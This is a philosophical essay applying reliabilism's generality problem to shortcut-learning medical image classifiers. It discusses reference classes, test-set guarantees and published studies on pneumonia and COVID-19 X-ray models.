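# The generality problem for reliabilism applied to shortcut-learning classifiers

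## Reliabilism, classifiers and shortcut learning

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Its best-known member, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a type of process that yields mostly true beliefs. On this view, someone who sees a dog across the room in daylight is justified in believing it is there, because eyesight seldom misleads in such conditions. If she believes her lottery ticket will win because she wants it to, her belief is unjustified, since wishful thinking is unreliable.

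The theory has a well-known gap, the generality problem. Whenever someone forms a belief, the process they use belongs to many types at once. Those types differ in how often they lead to truth, so we can't use process reliabilism to judge whether the belief is justified until we specify which type counts. Philosophers have argued over this since the late 1970s, mostly using examples about trees and newspapers for which nobody has reliability figures, but machine learning provides such figures. For example, a model that classifies chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" can be nearly always right on scans like the ones its builders used and wrong far more often on scans from another hospital. Engineers can measure both rates, but the measurements alone don't settle which rate matters when a doctor believes the model's output.

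### Process reliabilism

The standard form of reliabilism comes from Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?* He wanted to explain justification without using the word "justified" or related terms, much as a utilitarian tries to explain what makes an act right without calling anything "right". His explanation could therefore use terms like "true", "believes" and "causes", but not terms like "has good grounds".

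Goldman compared ways of forming beliefs that most people would fault (confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization) with perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection. The first group produces error much of the time, while the second mostly produces truth. He therefore proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the processes that cause it, meaning their tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The proposal also fits the judgment that some beliefs are better justified than others. A person who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a mountain goat than one who glimpses it briefly from far away, and long-distance glimpses do lead to error more often.

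On this view, whether a belief is justified depends on its cause, so even a true belief can be unjustified. Goldman gives the example of Nelson, who believes a complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief is necessarily true, yet he has no justification for it.

Goldman left two parts of his theory open. The first was how reliable a process must be. He expected no precise figure and said only that an imperfect process can still justify beliefs, so some justified beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that the share of true beliefs must presumably be a good deal higher than one half. The second was the meaning of "tendency". It could refer to how often a process actually yields truth over the long run, or to a propensity, meaning how often it would yield truth in circumstances that may never arise.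 Goldman left this vague on purpose because he thought the everyday notion of justification is vague in the same place. He wrote that people ordinarily assume the rate of truth they have observed would roughly hold up in the long run and in other realistic circumstances. That assumption is fair for perception and memory but fails for many classifiers, so the vagueness causes much more trouble when the theory is applied to them.

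### One event, many types

A process token is a single event of forming a belief, and a process type is a repeatable kind to which many tokens belong. Reliability depends on how often a process produces true beliefs, and only a type can do so 80 per cent of the time, to use Goldman's figure. A process reliabilist therefore judges each token by the type it falls under.

The problem is that any particular belief-forming process belongs to many types. The usual example comes from Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Smith, who knows trees well, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified. The process that produced it was visual, and visual processes in general are fairly reliable. It was also a process of judging that a maple is near from a distinctively maple-leafish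 look, which seems much more reliable than vision in general. And it was a process of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), and such processes are generally very unreliable. All three descriptions are true of the same event, and there are endlessly many others.

Later writers have added more far-fetched process types. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, list a perceptual process that occurs in middle-aged men on Wednesdays, and Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, has the tree-watcher wearing clean Converse shoes. Nobody thinks the shoes matter, but nothing in the bare statement of process reliabilism rules them out. Conee and Feldman call the theory "radically incomplete" without a rule for selecting the relevant type. They complain that philosophers often miss this when they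 take one natural description of how a belief came about, ask whether processes of that description are reliable, and report the answer as what reliabilism implies.

A reliabilist need not find one correct type. As Dutant and Olsson point out in a footnote, it would be enough to pick out a group of types that are all reliable or all unreliable. Having many types is therefore a problem only when some eligible types are reliable and others are not, as with vision and looking-through-obstructions in Smith's case.

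### Too narrow and too broad

Goldman anticipated the problem, noting that someone could define a process type so narrowly that only one instance of it ever occurs. He thought that people ordinarily group processes into broad types, but he could not say by what principle. He tentatively suggested that the relevant processes are content-neutral, meaning that they accept inputs on any subject. He meant this to exclude types such as "inferring whatever the Pope asserts", which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but still would not seem to justify the resulting beliefs.

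In *Reliability and Justification*, Feldman (1985) turned the problem into a dilemma. One side of it is the single case problem. Dutant and Olsson illustrate it with Jones, who reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery and believes it. If the relevant type contains only this event, the proportion of true beliefs is one out of one if Jones won and zero out of one if he did not. With types this narrow, every true belief is perfectly reliable and every false one perfectly unreliable, so reliability is the same as truth, and a lucky guess is no less reliable than a careful inference.

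The opposite difficulty, the no distinction problem, arises when the type is too broad. If the type is "reading", Jones's belief shares a type with beliefs that people get from horoscopes and encyclopedias, and the theory must treat them all as equally justified because it assigns justification by type. Conee and Feldman give a neater case against the type "brief and hasty scanning", which Goldman had used. One glance at a backyard is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in it, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves the tree has.

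Some process types are broader than a type with one member but narrower than reading. A reliabilist can say that "reading the local newspaper" is about right for Jones, and most people would agree. But the reliabilist still lacks a general rule for choosing such an intermediate type in each case.

### What a solution must do

Conee and Feldman set three conditions on such a rule, and these have served as the usual test for proposals ever since.

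The rule must be principled. Choosing a type case by case, after learning which beliefs are justified, doesn't explain why those beliefs are justified. They compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, but waiting until each race ends to say which type was suitable. The rule may be vague in places or sensitive to context, provided that it specifies a type whenever there is a definite fact about whether the belief is justified.

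A rule for assigning processes to types must also give defensible verdicts, meaning that the reliability of the types it selects plausibly matches how well justified the resulting beliefs are. A rule that sorted processes by the day of the week would be general but would not meet this requirement.

The rule must also stay true to the spirit of reliabilism, which means that a belief's justification must depend on the reliability of the process that produced it. Their example of a theory that fails this requirement has just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". The first is presumably reliable and the second is not, so the theory would give plausible verdicts. But sorting beliefs by whether their evidence is adequate already settles which ones are justified, so reliability adds nothing. This makes the theory a form of evidentialism, the rival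 view that justification depends on how well a person's evidence supports the belief.

In 1998, Conee and Feldman reviewed the candidate solutions they knew of and called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Beddor surveys the work since then and finds some sophisticated newer attempts. Beddor is cautiously optimistic about reliabilism but notes that whether these attempts succeed is still debated.

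Once the type of process is fixed, a reliabilist must still say in which situations its successes and failures count, a second task that Conee and Feldman mention and then set aside. For their purposes, they borrow the epistemologist William Alston's answer that a type is reliable if most of the beliefs it would produce, across the many kinds of circumstances people ordinarily meet, would be true. Beddor mentions other options, such as situations close to the believer's own, or situations that are normal for the process. The verdicts these answers give rarely differ much for a person's eyesight, but they often do for a classifier. The three conditions apply to the choice of situations as well as to the choice of type, and choosing a range because it gives the verdict one already wanted repeats the trick in the racehorse example.

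### Classifiers and accuracy

A classifier is a trained model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". The builders collect correctly labeled examples and use a training procedure to search a large space of possible rules for one that fits them, instead of writing the rule themselves.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set out the standard theory of how well such a rule will do. It starts from a distribution, an assignment of probabilities to pairs of input and label, which says how often each kind of case occurs. A distribution over emails might make newsletters common, ransom notes rare and messages in Finnish rarer still. If *f* is the classifier and *P* the distribution, then the accuracy of *f* is the probability that *f* gives the right label to a case drawn at random from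 *P*:

accuracy of *f* on *P* = probability that *f*(*X*) = *Y*, when the pair (*X*, *Y*) comes from *P*

Nobody can observe this number directly, so engineers estimate it. They randomly split their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to choose the rule, and a test set, which they hold back until they have chosen it. They hold back the test set because a very flexible rule can match the training examples perfectly, quirks included, and still fail on new ones, which is known as overfitting. A test set that played no part in the choice gives an unbiased estimate, and with enough test cases the estimate will very probably be close to the true accuracy.

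A classifier's accuracy depends on both the classifier and the distribution *P* of cases it is applied to, but people tend to leave out the distribution when they say that a model "is 94 per cent accurate". Suppose that a model for spotting cows gets 98 per cent of photographs right when the cow is standing on grass and 20 per cent right when it is standing on a beach. If 95 in 100 photographs show grass, its accuracy is about 94 per cent. If half of them do, it is 59 per cent. On beach photographs alone, it is 20 per cent. The model would give the same label to the same picture each time, so these figures differ only because the mix of photographs does. Philosophers and statisticians use the term "reference class" for the set of cases over which a proportion is taken, together with their relative frequencies.

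### Clever Hans and shortcuts

The cow example is a mild case of shortcut learning, which is common and which researchers had noticed in animals long before there were classifiers. In the early twentieth century, a horse named Hans drew crowds in Germany by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his questioners rather than doing arithmetic. They unknowingly made small movements as the taps approached the right number. Hans could not answer correctly when the questioner did not know the answer.

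Clever Hans became famous because he usually answered correctly when the questioner knew the answer. In machine learning, a Clever Hans case is one where a model gives right answers by using a shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the word "shortcut" its current meaning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder testing conditions, such as those of the real world. The feature that such a rule relies on is called a shortcut feature, or often just a shortcut. It predicts the label in the data used to build and test the model, but it is not what the task is about and may stop predicting the label elsewhere. For example, grass is a shortcut for the label "cow". Geirhos and colleagues also recount the case of a pneumonia model that had learned to identify which hospital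 system a scan came from, using cues such as a metal token visible on the image, and then relied on how common pneumonia was in that system.

In their own demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use only the shapes' locations.

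Geirhos and colleagues observe that at least three rules would have passed the first test: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. However many test pictures there are, they can distinguish these rules only if they come from a different distribution than the training pictures. Only the rule that people had in mind, which Geirhos and colleagues call the intended solution, keeps working when position and size vary. They concede that which solution is intended is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have firm expectations about it. This makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a shortcut without mentioning a range of cases, since the training data fit shape and position equally well.

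### Reliabilism about algorithms

The main attempt to apply reliabilism to algorithms is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, first developed for computer simulations. They argued that nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but researchers may still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is a reliable process. They named four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Technical performance, scientific practice and the judgment of a research community all serve as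 indicators of reliability. High accuracy alone is not enough. Durán's example is a 2016 network that sorted ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and scored 0.954, where 1 is perfect, on a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. He denies that this justified anyone in believing that a given person was a criminal. Grote and colleagues object that the view may presuppose what it is meant to provide, since it relies on settled standards in fields whose standards machine learning is changing. Another gap is closer to the generality problem. Durán understands reliability as a propensity and quotes Alston, for whom a reliable instrument usually delivers favourable results "over an appropriate range of cases", but this definition can't be applied until someone specifies which range is appropriate.

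A radiologist feeds a scan to a pneumonia classifier, reads "pneumonia" and believes it. She might judge the classifier by its accuracy on held-out scans from the hospitals where its builders worked, on scans of patients in her own department, on every scan that a hospital could plausibly produce, or only on scans almost exactly like the one in front of her. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, its accuracy can differ greatly across these ranges of cases. Very narrow ranges bring back the single case problem, and very wide ones may leave almost no classifier reliable. A process reliabilist therefore has to specify which cases, and with what relative frequencies, should be used to calculate the proportion of correct outputs when a user believes what a classifier reports.

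## What is reliable, and over what range of inputs

The phrase "the relevant type" covers several separate choices. When the radiologist believes the pneumonia classifier, a reliabilist first has to say what needs to be reliable, which Conee and Feldman call the bearer of reliability. It could be the trained network, the network plus the scanners and software that feed it, or the whole arrangement, including the radiologist who reads the screen. The reliabilist also needs a range, meaning the cases that count toward the bearer's record and how often each kind occurs, and a measure, meaning a rule for judging from that record whether the bearer is reliable. When people disagree about whether a shortcut classifier is reliable, they usually agree on the bearer and the measure but have different ranges in mind.

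### Accuracy as a function of classifier and distribution

Let *R*(*f*, *P*) be the accuracy of classifier *f* on distribution *P*, so that the range is always explicit. Here *P* is the range, *R* is the measure, and *f* is the bearer in the simplest case, where the bearer is just the network.

Textbook treatments include *P*, but in a way that makes it easy to forget. For example, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) refers to "the true distribution", where "the" suggests there is only one. *Robustness quantification* (2025) distinguishes the training distribution from the test distribution, and notes that people often tacitly assume they are equal.

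Suppose a disease is present in half of all scans, and every scan carries a tag showing whether scanner A or scanner B produced it. In the hospital where the builders collected their data, staff send patients to scanner A when they already suspect the disease, so tag A usually goes with disease and tag B with health. Let *p* be the probability that the tag agrees with the diagnosis in this way, and suppose *p* is the same for sick and healthy patients.

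Classifier S reads only the tag, answering "disease" for A and "healthy" for B. Out of 1,000 scans, 500 show disease and 500 are healthy. On average, S gets 500*p* of each group right, or 1,000*p* in total, so *R*(S, *P*) = *p*. Classifier C ignores the tag and reads the pathology, and is right 85 per cent of the time whatever *p* is.

| *p* (how often the tag agrees with the diagnosis) | Accuracy of S | Accuracy of C |
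|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 85% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 85% |

At *p* = 0.95, the shortcut classifier S is more accurate than the classifier that uses the lungs. At 0.50, as in a hospital that assigns scanners at random, the tag carries no information and S is only as accurate as a coin flip. At 0.10, which could occur in a hospital that keeps scanner A for routine checks on healthy people, S is much less accurate than a coin flip. The two classifiers are equally accurate at *p* = 0.85, so which one is more accurate depends on *P*.

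S is plausible, although no real classifier would hold at exactly 85 per cent everywhere. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine*, describe medical image classifiers that rely on nonmedical information accidentally encoded in the images. They add that people usually detect such shortcuts only once the classifier starts misclassifying, because the network is opaque and no theory limits which associations it may use. In the example above, a team that tested S and C on scans from the first hospital would see S make a third as many mistakes as C, and would have good reason to release S.

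The choice of range leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose a fraction *w* of the cases comes from a hospital where *p* is 0.95 and the rest from one where *p* is 0.10. Then S's accuracy on the mixture is

*R*(S, *P*) = 0.95*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*)

With equal shares of cases from the two hospitals, overall accuracy is 52.5 per cent. It rises to 80 per cent when the first hospital's share, *w*, is 0.70/0.85, or about 82 per cent. For any classifier and any way of sorting cases into groups, overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Shifting weight between the worst group and the best can therefore produce any value from the lowest group accuracy to the highest, but no mix of cases can produce a value outside that range.

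The width of that interval depends on how one draws the groups. If one group contains the scans where the tag agrees with the diagnosis and the other contains those where it disagrees, S is right on all of the first and none of the second, so reweighting the groups can give S any accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent. It doesn't change C's accuracy, which is the same in both groups. This is a real but limited advantage, because reweighting groups based on how faint the signs of disease are would presumably change C's accuracy too.

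### Is the choice of range part of the generality problem?

Epistemologists separated these two questions before applying them to classifiers. In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons (2019) points out that reliability depends on both the process and the environment, so a complete reliabilism needs a way to sort environments as well as processes. He imagines a process that yields mostly true beliefs "over here by these rocks" but not a few feet away. Does it count as reliable by the rocks? What if it stayed reliable for a few miles, or as far as the next planet?

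Reliabilists disagree about which situations count when assessing whether a process is reliable. The candidates Lyons lists include the environment where the person uses the process, its counterpart in the actual world, "normal" worlds, the environment for which the process was designed, and a broad range of possible worlds. He treats this as a dispute about what it means to call something reliable, separate from the question of which process type is being called reliable. Conee and Feldman similarly call the choice of situations a "second necessary task", and they hold that the generality problem arises whichever situations are chosen.

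On this division, the main candidates for judging a classifier all concern range. Choosing the test distribution, the deployment population (the cases on which people use the model after its release), or all plausible inputs specifies *P* but not *f*. S performs the same computation in every hospital, so we could not decide whether to judge it by the 95 per cent or the 10 by describing that computation better.

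Whether this is still the generality problem is partly a matter of naming. Lyons reserves the name for the typing of processes, because most people use it that way and because process types matter for other questions in epistemology too. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, gives a more substantial argument, about the choice of period over which to count a process's outputs. If we settled which outputs count, we would know how reliable every process type is, but not which type matters for a given belief. Settling the type, say visual experience in bad lighting, would still leave open which of its outputs to count. One proposal might solve both problems, but Frise argues that they would still be distinct, just as someone's gambling and drinking are distinct problems even if the same therapy cures both.

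Baumann (2009), in *Reliabilism*, treats the generality problem as a special case of the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says the reference class problem arises when the probability of something can change depending on how we classify it. Baumann argues that this wider problem remains even if we know exactly which process someone used. In his example, Ernie looks at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. All the other barns on that farm are fakes. No other farm in the village has any fakes, but the other villages in the county are full of them. So looking is reliable for this one barn, unreliable on the farm, reliable across the village and unreliable across the county. Baumann doubts that any fact makes one of these areas the right one.

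It is difficult to draw a sharp line between type and range because a restriction can move from one to the other. "Believing S about a scan from the first hospital" is a process type with a reliability of 95 per cent. "Believing S", judged over scans from the first hospital, is also 95 per cent reliable, so we can't tell from the figure whether the restriction belongs to the type or the range.

Including the hospital in the process type needs a different defense from including it in the range, though. To include it in the process type, one has to argue that beliefs formed there come about in a different way, but S does nothing different there, and neither does a user who simply believes S. Lyons's rule for typing admits only factors that affect the processing, so it would exclude the hospital. To include the hospital in the range, one need only argue that performance there is what matters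 for this belief, perhaps because the user formed it there. It therefore seems better to keep the two problems separate. A reliabilist who solved the typing problem would still have to choose between reliability figures of 95, 50 and 10 per cent.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates two versions of the reference class problem. The epistemic version concerns how someone should choose a class when different classes give different probabilities. A hospital manager deciding which validation figures to consult has this problem, and can solve it well enough for her purposes. The metaphysical version affects theories on which each event has one true probability. A process reliabilist is in a similar position if he holds that there is a fact about whether the radiologist's belief is justified, because something must then determine which figure counts.

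### What the bearer includes

So far the bearer of reliability has been the network alone, but several philosophers think it should include more. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that for generative AI in science we should evaluate the workflow around a model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, sometimes produces detailed structures where none exist. It also gives its predictions confidence scores, which biologists use, along with what they already know about proteins that lack a fixed shape, to decide which parts to rely on. The workflow can therefore be more reliable than the model inside it. Rathkopf discusses generative models, but the point also applies to classifiers. If a hospital's software accepted only scans from sites where S had done well, the software and S together would be more reliable than S alone. Durán (2025), in *In defense of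 reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, similarly says in a note that the process includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people design, use and maintain it.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, go further and include the user in the process. They argue that process reliabilism is about beliefs, and that a belief based on a computer's output comes partly from what the person does after seeing it. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another. They distinguish "computer reliability", which engineers measure with figures like accuracy, from "human-computer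 reliability", which is what matters for justification. Similarly, a police officer who doesn't know that the robot's radiation map detects radiation from solid objects could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

This seems right about what reliabilism requires, although the two operators in the door example don't form quite the same belief, since one is certain and the other isn't. The scanner tags give a cleaner case. Suppose half of the scans come from the hospital where *p* is 0.95 and half from the one where it is 0.10. A novice believes S every time and is right 52.5 per cent of the time. An expert who knows about the tags believes S only on scans from the first hospital, and 95 per cent of the beliefs she bases on it are right. If both are given the same scan from the first hospital, they see the same output and form the same belief, but the expert's way of forming beliefs is far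 more reliable.

The expert's process is far more reliable than the novice's if scans from both hospitals count. If only scans from the first hospital count, both are 95 per cent reliable and the expert's knowledge makes no difference. So a reliabilist who includes the user must still choose a range, and the choice is more complicated because what a user knows affects which outputs she believes. Comparing ranges is easier if we imagine a user who believes whatever the screen shows, since her reliability is *R*(*f*, *P*).

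Lyons also mentions, and sets aside, the question of how far back in time the bearer, a process, goes. For a classifier, the question is whether training belongs to the process. Someone who thinks it does could fault S even in a hospital where S does well, because its training procedure rewards any feature that predicts the label.

### From a record to a verdict

Even after we fix what we are assessing and over what range of inputs, we still have to decide whether being right 85 per cent of the time counts as reliable. Goldman gave little guidance. Frise reports that in 1986 Goldman put the minimum somewhere above 50 per cent true beliefs, and then made the weaker claim that it was probably not less than 50 per cent.

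Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold depends on what is morally at stake. They draw on a well-known pair of cases in which a driver sees a long line at the bank on Friday and goes home, because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. Most people would say he knows it will be open if little depends on depositing his check, but many would say he doesn't know, and ought to check the hours, if missing the deposit would be disastrous. The idea that practical stakes can affect knowledge or justification is called pragmatic encroachment. Philosophers dispute it, and Schmidt and Blatt's claim is conditional on it. If stakes do matter in this way, 85 per cent might be enough for deciding which scans a radiologist opens first but far too low for deciding who has surgery.

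However, a higher threshold is useful only once the range is right, because it doesn't rule out shortcuts by itself. If the threshold is 90 per cent because lives are at stake, C fails everywhere, while S still passes as long as the range is the first hospital.

Proportion correct also gives all errors equal weight, which Baumann says he assumes for simplicity. C gets 15 of 100 scans wrong. If all 15 are false alarms, 15 healthy people have an unnecessary follow-up, and if all 15 are misses, 15 of the 50 sick patients go home untreated. Accuracy is 85 per cent either way, which is why Schmidt and Blatt want separate limits for false positives and false negatives.

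The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that some errors are so bad that a single one can undermine the claim that an algorithm is reliable, even if it barely affects the proportion of correct outputs. Durán sets out this objection and tries to answer it. He illustrates it with face-matching software that nearly always identifies the right suspect but then names an innocent person. He also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because a number in its guidance software was too large for the space allotted to it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

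Durán agrees that this is a serious challenge but denies that one terrible error always shows an algorithm to be unreliable. He thinks the right response depends on the source of the error. If it was a random glitch, users may go on regarding the algorithm as reliable. They can check by running it again under similar conditions, since a repeat of the error is strong evidence that it is systematic. If changed conditions caused the error, as when people start wearing surgical masks in front of a face-recognition system, users should suspend their assessment until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. If the evidence of reliability was the wrong kind, they should replace it with better evidence. And if nobody had thought to look for the relevant evidence, the wider community has to debate whether the algorithm should still be considered reliable. Durán's example of the last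 case is NarxCare, a program that wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

The test for random glitches will seldom help a classifier. A trained network normally gives the same label to the same scan, so every mistake by S or C, including C's ordinary misses, would recur on a second run. Most cases therefore depend on Durán's other conditions, which seem to change the range more than the measure. The Ariane software was fine for Ariane 4's flights, and the face-recognition system is fine for bare faces. Durán says NarxCare was reliable for all other cases, "but not for Kathryn".

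These restrictions are more legitimate when people can apply them before knowing whether the classifier is right. Border guards can see whether a traveler is wearing a mask, so they can use the range "faces without masks." "Patients without pets' prescriptions in their records" is acceptable for the same reason. "Everyone except Kathryn" is not a legitimate range if she is excluded only because the classifier got her wrong, since any classifier is reliable once its mistakes are removed.

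## The test distribution as the reference class

The simplest choice of range is the one the builders already used. On this proposal, a classifier's reliability is its accuracy on the test distribution, which its held-out test cases come from. The pneumonia classifier is reliable if it correctly labels enough scans of the kind its builders held back for testing.

One advantage of this proposal is that it nearly always gives a definite answer, because almost every classifier has a test set. Engineers have also measured that answer, whereas nobody has measured how often Smith is right about maples. Another advantage is that the builders fix the test set before the radiologist forms her belief. Nobody can adjust the range afterward to get a preferred verdict, so Conee and Feldman's complaint about choosing the type after the fact doesn't apply.

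The proposal also does not count every classifier as reliable. In an example from Grote and colleagues, a deep neural network trained on white noise would overfit and score no better than chance on held-out cases, so the proposal would correctly count it as unreliable.

### What a test score guarantees

Suppose that the *n* test cases are independent draws from *P*, and that the builders chose the classifier *f* without looking at them. Then *f* gets each case right with probability *R*(*f*, *P*), and measuring its accuracy is like estimating the bias of a coin by tossing it *n* times. Let *r* be the share of test cases that *f* gets right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often *r* will be far from the true accuracy:

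probability that *r* differs from *R*(*f*, *P*) by *ε* or more ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nε*²)

If we set the right-hand side equal to *δ*, the risk of being misled that we are willing to run, and solve for *ε*, we get

*ε* = √( ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

So with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the measured accuracy is within *ε* of the true accuracy. For 10,000 test cases and *δ* = 0.05, ln(2/*δ*) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives an *ε* of 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 cases the margin is 4.3 points, and with 100 it is 13.6. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

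The guarantee assumes independent draws. Several scans of one patient aren't independent, so a test set with 10,000 scans of 3,000 people gives a weaker guarantee than the formula suggests. It also assumes that the builders didn't use the test set to choose the classifier. If 1,000 classifiers guess at random on a test set of 100 scans, half of them showing disease, the luckiest will typically get about 66 right, which is outside the 13.6-point margin around its true accuracy of 50 per cent. This is why Grote and colleagues say that builders can use a test set only once.

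The inequality assumes nothing about *P* or how *f* works, so it holds whether the classifier relies on scanner tags or on the lungs. That generality is also why the guarantee can't extend to any other distribution. Each test case is informative because *f* gets it right with probability *R*(*f*, *P*). If a case comes from a different distribution *Q*, *f* gets it right with probability *R*(*f*, *Q*), and nothing in the derivation connects the two probabilities. Collecting more cases from *P* therefore improves only the estimate of *R*(*f*, *P*).

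The two accuracies must be close if the distributions nearly coincide. If *Q* consists of 97 per cent cases drawn from *P* and 3 per cent others, the others can change the accuracy by at most 3 points. But to use this fact, an engineer needs information about *Q* that a test set drawn from *P* doesn't provide.

### Measured shortcut cases

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse". Heatmaps then showed which parts of a photograph had contributed most to its label. On horse pictures, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was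 often brightest in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small source tag there, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag made the model's evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

Both test scores come from the distribution of PASCAL VOC photographs, in which the tag correlates with horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the Fisher vector model to do badly on horses elsewhere, but they report no accuracy for it on a second collection. The edited photographs show what the model relies on, but they don't establish its accuracy on any other distribution. Most horse photographs don't have a tag, and a wider analysis of the heatmaps showed that the model also relied on riders and the wooden hurdles used in show jumping.

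For chest X-rays, performance has been measured both inside and outside the test distribution. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. Its main measure was AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher pneumonia score to a random scan with pneumonia than to a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90 per cent of labels are correct, because AUC measures how well a model ranks scans before anyone picks a cut-off for labelling a scan "pneumonia".

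A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from those two systems together, and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. On held-out Mount Sinai scans alone it got 0.805, and on NIH scans alone 0.733. The pooled figure can be higher than both of its parts because the AUC is the proportion of pairs, each with one positive and one negative scan, that the network ranks correctly, and many pairs in the pooled set have one scan from each hospital. This couldn't happen with accuracy, which is an average over groups. About 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's scans were positive for pneumonia, against about 1 per cent of NIH's. Given those rates and the sizes of the two test sets, the positive scan is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH in roughly 73 per cent of the pairs, and a network can rank all of those correctly just by telling the hospitals apart.

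A rule that ranked scans by hospital alone, ignoring the images, scored 0.861 on the pooled set. Networks can tell the hospitals apart. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai scans.

So the 0.931 is accurate for a mixture of scans from two hospitals, which a doctor working in either one would never see. The network did about as well in Indiana as it had within Mount Sinai. Its score was lower in Indiana than on the mixture mostly because it no longer benefited from comparing patients across hospitals, a benefit it also lacked within each of its home hospitals. Networks trained at a single hospital system show a more ordinary drop when tested at the other. The one trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 on its own held-out scans to 0.717 at NIH, and the one trained at NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at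 Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at home, although only 39 Indiana scans showed pneumonia, so those estimates are rough.

The hospitals differed in many ways, including how they labeled scans, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between two hospital systems. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of each group overall. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives the results.

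| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out scans with the same rates | AUC on Indiana scans |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Each figure in the middle column comes from a different test distribution, with the same split as the training data. Those in the right column all come from Indiana. The two columns rank the five networks in exactly opposite orders. The small differences within the Indiana column could be due to chance, but the overall pattern counts against the proposal. If reliability is accuracy on the test distribution, or any similar measure of performance there, the most reliable of these networks is the one that did worst in a new hospital.

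DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case that was common early in the pandemic. They built a dataset like those used to train many published COVID-19 detectors. Its 408 positive X-rays came from an online archive that collected images from scientific papers and websites, and its 112,120 negative X-rays came from NIH. Any systematic difference between the two archives therefore matched the label perfectly. Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out X-rays from it, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The high score measures performance on a distribution in which every positive X-ray comes from one archive and every negative X-ray from another, a mix that no hospital sees. The Valencia score measures performance on a second distribution,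 of patients from one region. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out X-rays from their own dataset but badly on the first one.

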